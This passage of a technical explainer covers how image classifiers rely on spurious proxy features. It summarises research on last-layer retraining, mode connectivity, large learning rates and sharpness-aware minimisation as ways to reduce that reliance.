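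The last layer's 76.1% is the share of the gap that closes when only the last layer trains on clean data, which here would cut the error from 25.3% to about 9%. Across the datasets and network types, this share ranged from 67% to 88%, which fits well with the success of last-layer retraining. In practice, however, a new last layer usually has only a small clean training set, not the full one used for the hybrid.

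The earlier layers also contribute to the problem. Training the first five blocks on clean data and only the last layer on skewed data removed almost all of the gap. The shortcut depended on both features that made the proxy easy to use and a last layer that used them, so changing either could prevent most of the damage.

Changing a single earlier block has much less predictable effects. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. In the ResNet-18, taking only the fifth block from the clean network removed 66% of the gap. In a VGG-11, the same replacement raised the error on faces from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the clean block was poorly suited to passing on the proxy, so the other blocks corrupted the core features by mixing the proxy with them.

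The dataset and the type of network explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding took place, so an edit that works on one network may need to target different layers in another. The two measures partly predicted which blocks would benefit from a different learning rate or from having their weights frozen, but they did not predict the effect of changing the penalty on large weights.

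### Paths between the two solutions

Another way to measure the separation between a network that uses a proxy and one that uses the core feature is to move gradually from one set of weights to the other. On a straight path, the weights at each point are

(1 − t) × first network + t × second network,

with t going from 0 to 1. If the loss rises above the weighted average of its values at the two ends, there is a barrier between the networks.

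Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this on CIFAR-10 images with a small box whose position indicated the class. One network was trained with the boxes and relied on them, and the other was trained without them. The straight path between the two networks' weights had a barrier, which remained after the researchers matched up the networks' neurons. They checked this because reordering the neurons within a layer changes where its weights are stored but not what the network computes, so a difference in ordering alone could have caused the barrier.

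Lubana and colleagues found curved paths between the two solutions along which the loss stays low. The solutions therefore belong to one connected region, but the straight path between them passes through networks with higher loss. They conjecture that a barrier on the straight path, after accounting for the ordering of neurons, always means that two networks use different features, but they proved this only for a simple network with one hidden layer. They also cite concurrent work by Juneja and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in language models.

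Networks can also differ in their reliance on a proxy without a loss barrier between them. If the earlier layers are fixed, the usual classification loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so on a straight path between two settings of those weights, the loss never rises above the weighted average of its values at the two ends. Retraining only the last layer therefore never crosses a barrier, even when it greatly reduces reliance on the proxy.

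Lubana and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train networks further on pictures without boxes. At a small or medium learning rate, the networks still followed the box, and there was usually no loss barrier between the old and new weights. A large learning rate produced a barrier and made the networks ignore the box, but large steps can also destroy useful features learned in the original training.

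They then designed a fine-tuning method to create a barrier. It adds two terms to the usual loss. One raises the loss at random points between the old and new weights, and the other makes the activations for each class similar with and without the box. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 pictures without boxes. In the original training set, 60% of the pictures had a box.

| Method | No box | Box in a random position | Box kept, picture replaced |
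|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a barrier | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

In the last column, the box determines the label, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%. Only the new method brought the score down to that level. It was less successful with 100 classes, where chance is about 1%. When 90% of the original training pictures had boxes, the network still scored 46.0%.

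Last-layer retraining did much worse here than on Waterbirds, probably partly because of the data. In a balanced set, the proxy is present and often wrong, so relying on it raises the loss. The 2,500 pictures contained no boxes, so training on them did not directly penalise a network for relying on boxes. The new method had an advantage because its two extra terms also used pictures with boxes. Removing a proxy from the fine-tuning data may therefore be less effective than keeping it and breaking its link with the label.

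### Large learning rates

Training choices can also reduce reliance on a proxy from the start. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate across several kinds of data:

- artificial tasks, including parities and the stars and moons described earlier;
- digits and photographs with planted proxies, such as colour or a second digit;
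- Waterbirds and celebrity faces;
- standard photograph collections, including ImageNet.

They measured a network's accuracy when the proxy no longer predicted the label, and how well the network withstood pruning. For the second measure, called prunability, they removed between 10% and 90% of the neurons or filters, divided the accuracy after pruning by the original accuracy, and combined these ratios. For example, if a network's accuracy falls from 90% to 45% when it loses half its neurons, its ratio at that level is 0.5.

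Larger learning rates generally improved both accuracy and prunability until training became unstable. For ResNet-18 on coloured digits, accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% and prunability from 0.25 to 0.77 over the rates tested. The effect depended strongly on the network and the data. On digits paired with photographs, the accuracy of a simple fully connected network stayed at about 35% whatever the learning rate. A transformer's worst-group accuracy on faces ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

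Barsbey and colleagues attribute the lower reliance to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network follows the proxy and misclassifies the exceptions. Large steps make its weights and scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in these mistakes. Suppose that 1 example in 40 is an exception, and that the network favours the proxy's answer by the same score gap on every example:

| Score gap | Loss per exception | Loss per other example | Exceptions' share of total loss | Exceptions' share of total influence |
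|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 5.01 | 0.007 | 95% | 79% |

The last column shows influence, measured as in the XOR analysis by the probability the network gives to the wrong label. Once the exceptions dominate, a large step can disrupt the part of the network that relies on the proxy. Barsbey and colleagues argue that with small steps, the network can keep the proxy and memorise the exceptions.

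The researchers set the learning rate themselves, so the experiments clearly show that changing it changes both outcomes. The evidence that confident mistakes are the cause is weaker. The peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training correlated strongly with final accuracy, but the learning rate affects many other things that could explain both that share and the accuracy. In one experiment with networks trained on CIFAR-10, lowering the rate after 1,000 steps gave almost the same accuracy as keeping it high throughout, which supports an early effect.

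The results also do not show that stability in the weights reduces reliance on proxies. Barsbey and colleagues separated stability from proxy reliance by averaging the weights of several networks. They also tested a form of sharpness-aware training on the digits paired with photographs. The highest prunability it reached at any setting was 0.77, compared with 0.69 in the learning-rate experiments, but its highest accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 47.5%. A network can therefore withstand pruning well and still rely on a proxy.

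### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. It calculates the gradient there, then applies it to the original weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) found that this helps networks learn several predictive features instead of only the easiest one.

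They explain the effect without relying on flatness, which is a doubtful measure in any case. The temporary move mainly weakens the features that the network already uses well. Suppose the last layer gives an easy feature a weight of 3 and a harder one a weight of 1, and the move reduces these to 2 and 0.9. This has two effects on the gradient:

1. The network is less confident on examples that the easy feature gets right, so these examples have more influence and can help it learn the harder feature.
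2. Relative to the easy feature, the harder feature's share of the update grows, because its weight is now 45% of the easy feature's instead of 33%.

In an artificial task with an easy linear feature and a harder spiral one, the researchers produced each effect separately. Each one helped the network learn the spiral, and together they matched the full benefit of a simplified form of the method. This is good causal evidence for that task. In real image networks, the influence of different examples also became more even, but the researchers could not measure the second effect directly.

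For real images, they measured how well a new last layer could read each feature from the trained network. These are the error rates:

| Dataset | Core feature, ordinary | Core feature, sharpness-aware | Proxy, ordinary | Proxy, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |

Networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation learned both features better, including the proxy. Springer and colleagues trained each new last layer on balanced data, so their results show that the method improves the features available for last-layer retraining, but not that it reduces reliance on the proxy when the original last layer is kept.

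### The need for labels

Last-layer retraining requires someone to name the proxy and label enough examples to balance the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method by Shikai Qiu and others that reduces this need. It retrains the last layer on held-out examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss, many of which are likely to be exceptions to the proxy. Mislabeled examples also have a high loss, so the method could give them more weight too.

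Large learning rates and sharpness-aware minimisation need no group labels during training, but someone still has to choose the learning rate or the size of the temporary move, and ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field use group labels to choose such settings, even methods that train without them. Those labels do not exist for a proxy that nobody has noticed, such as a compression trace.
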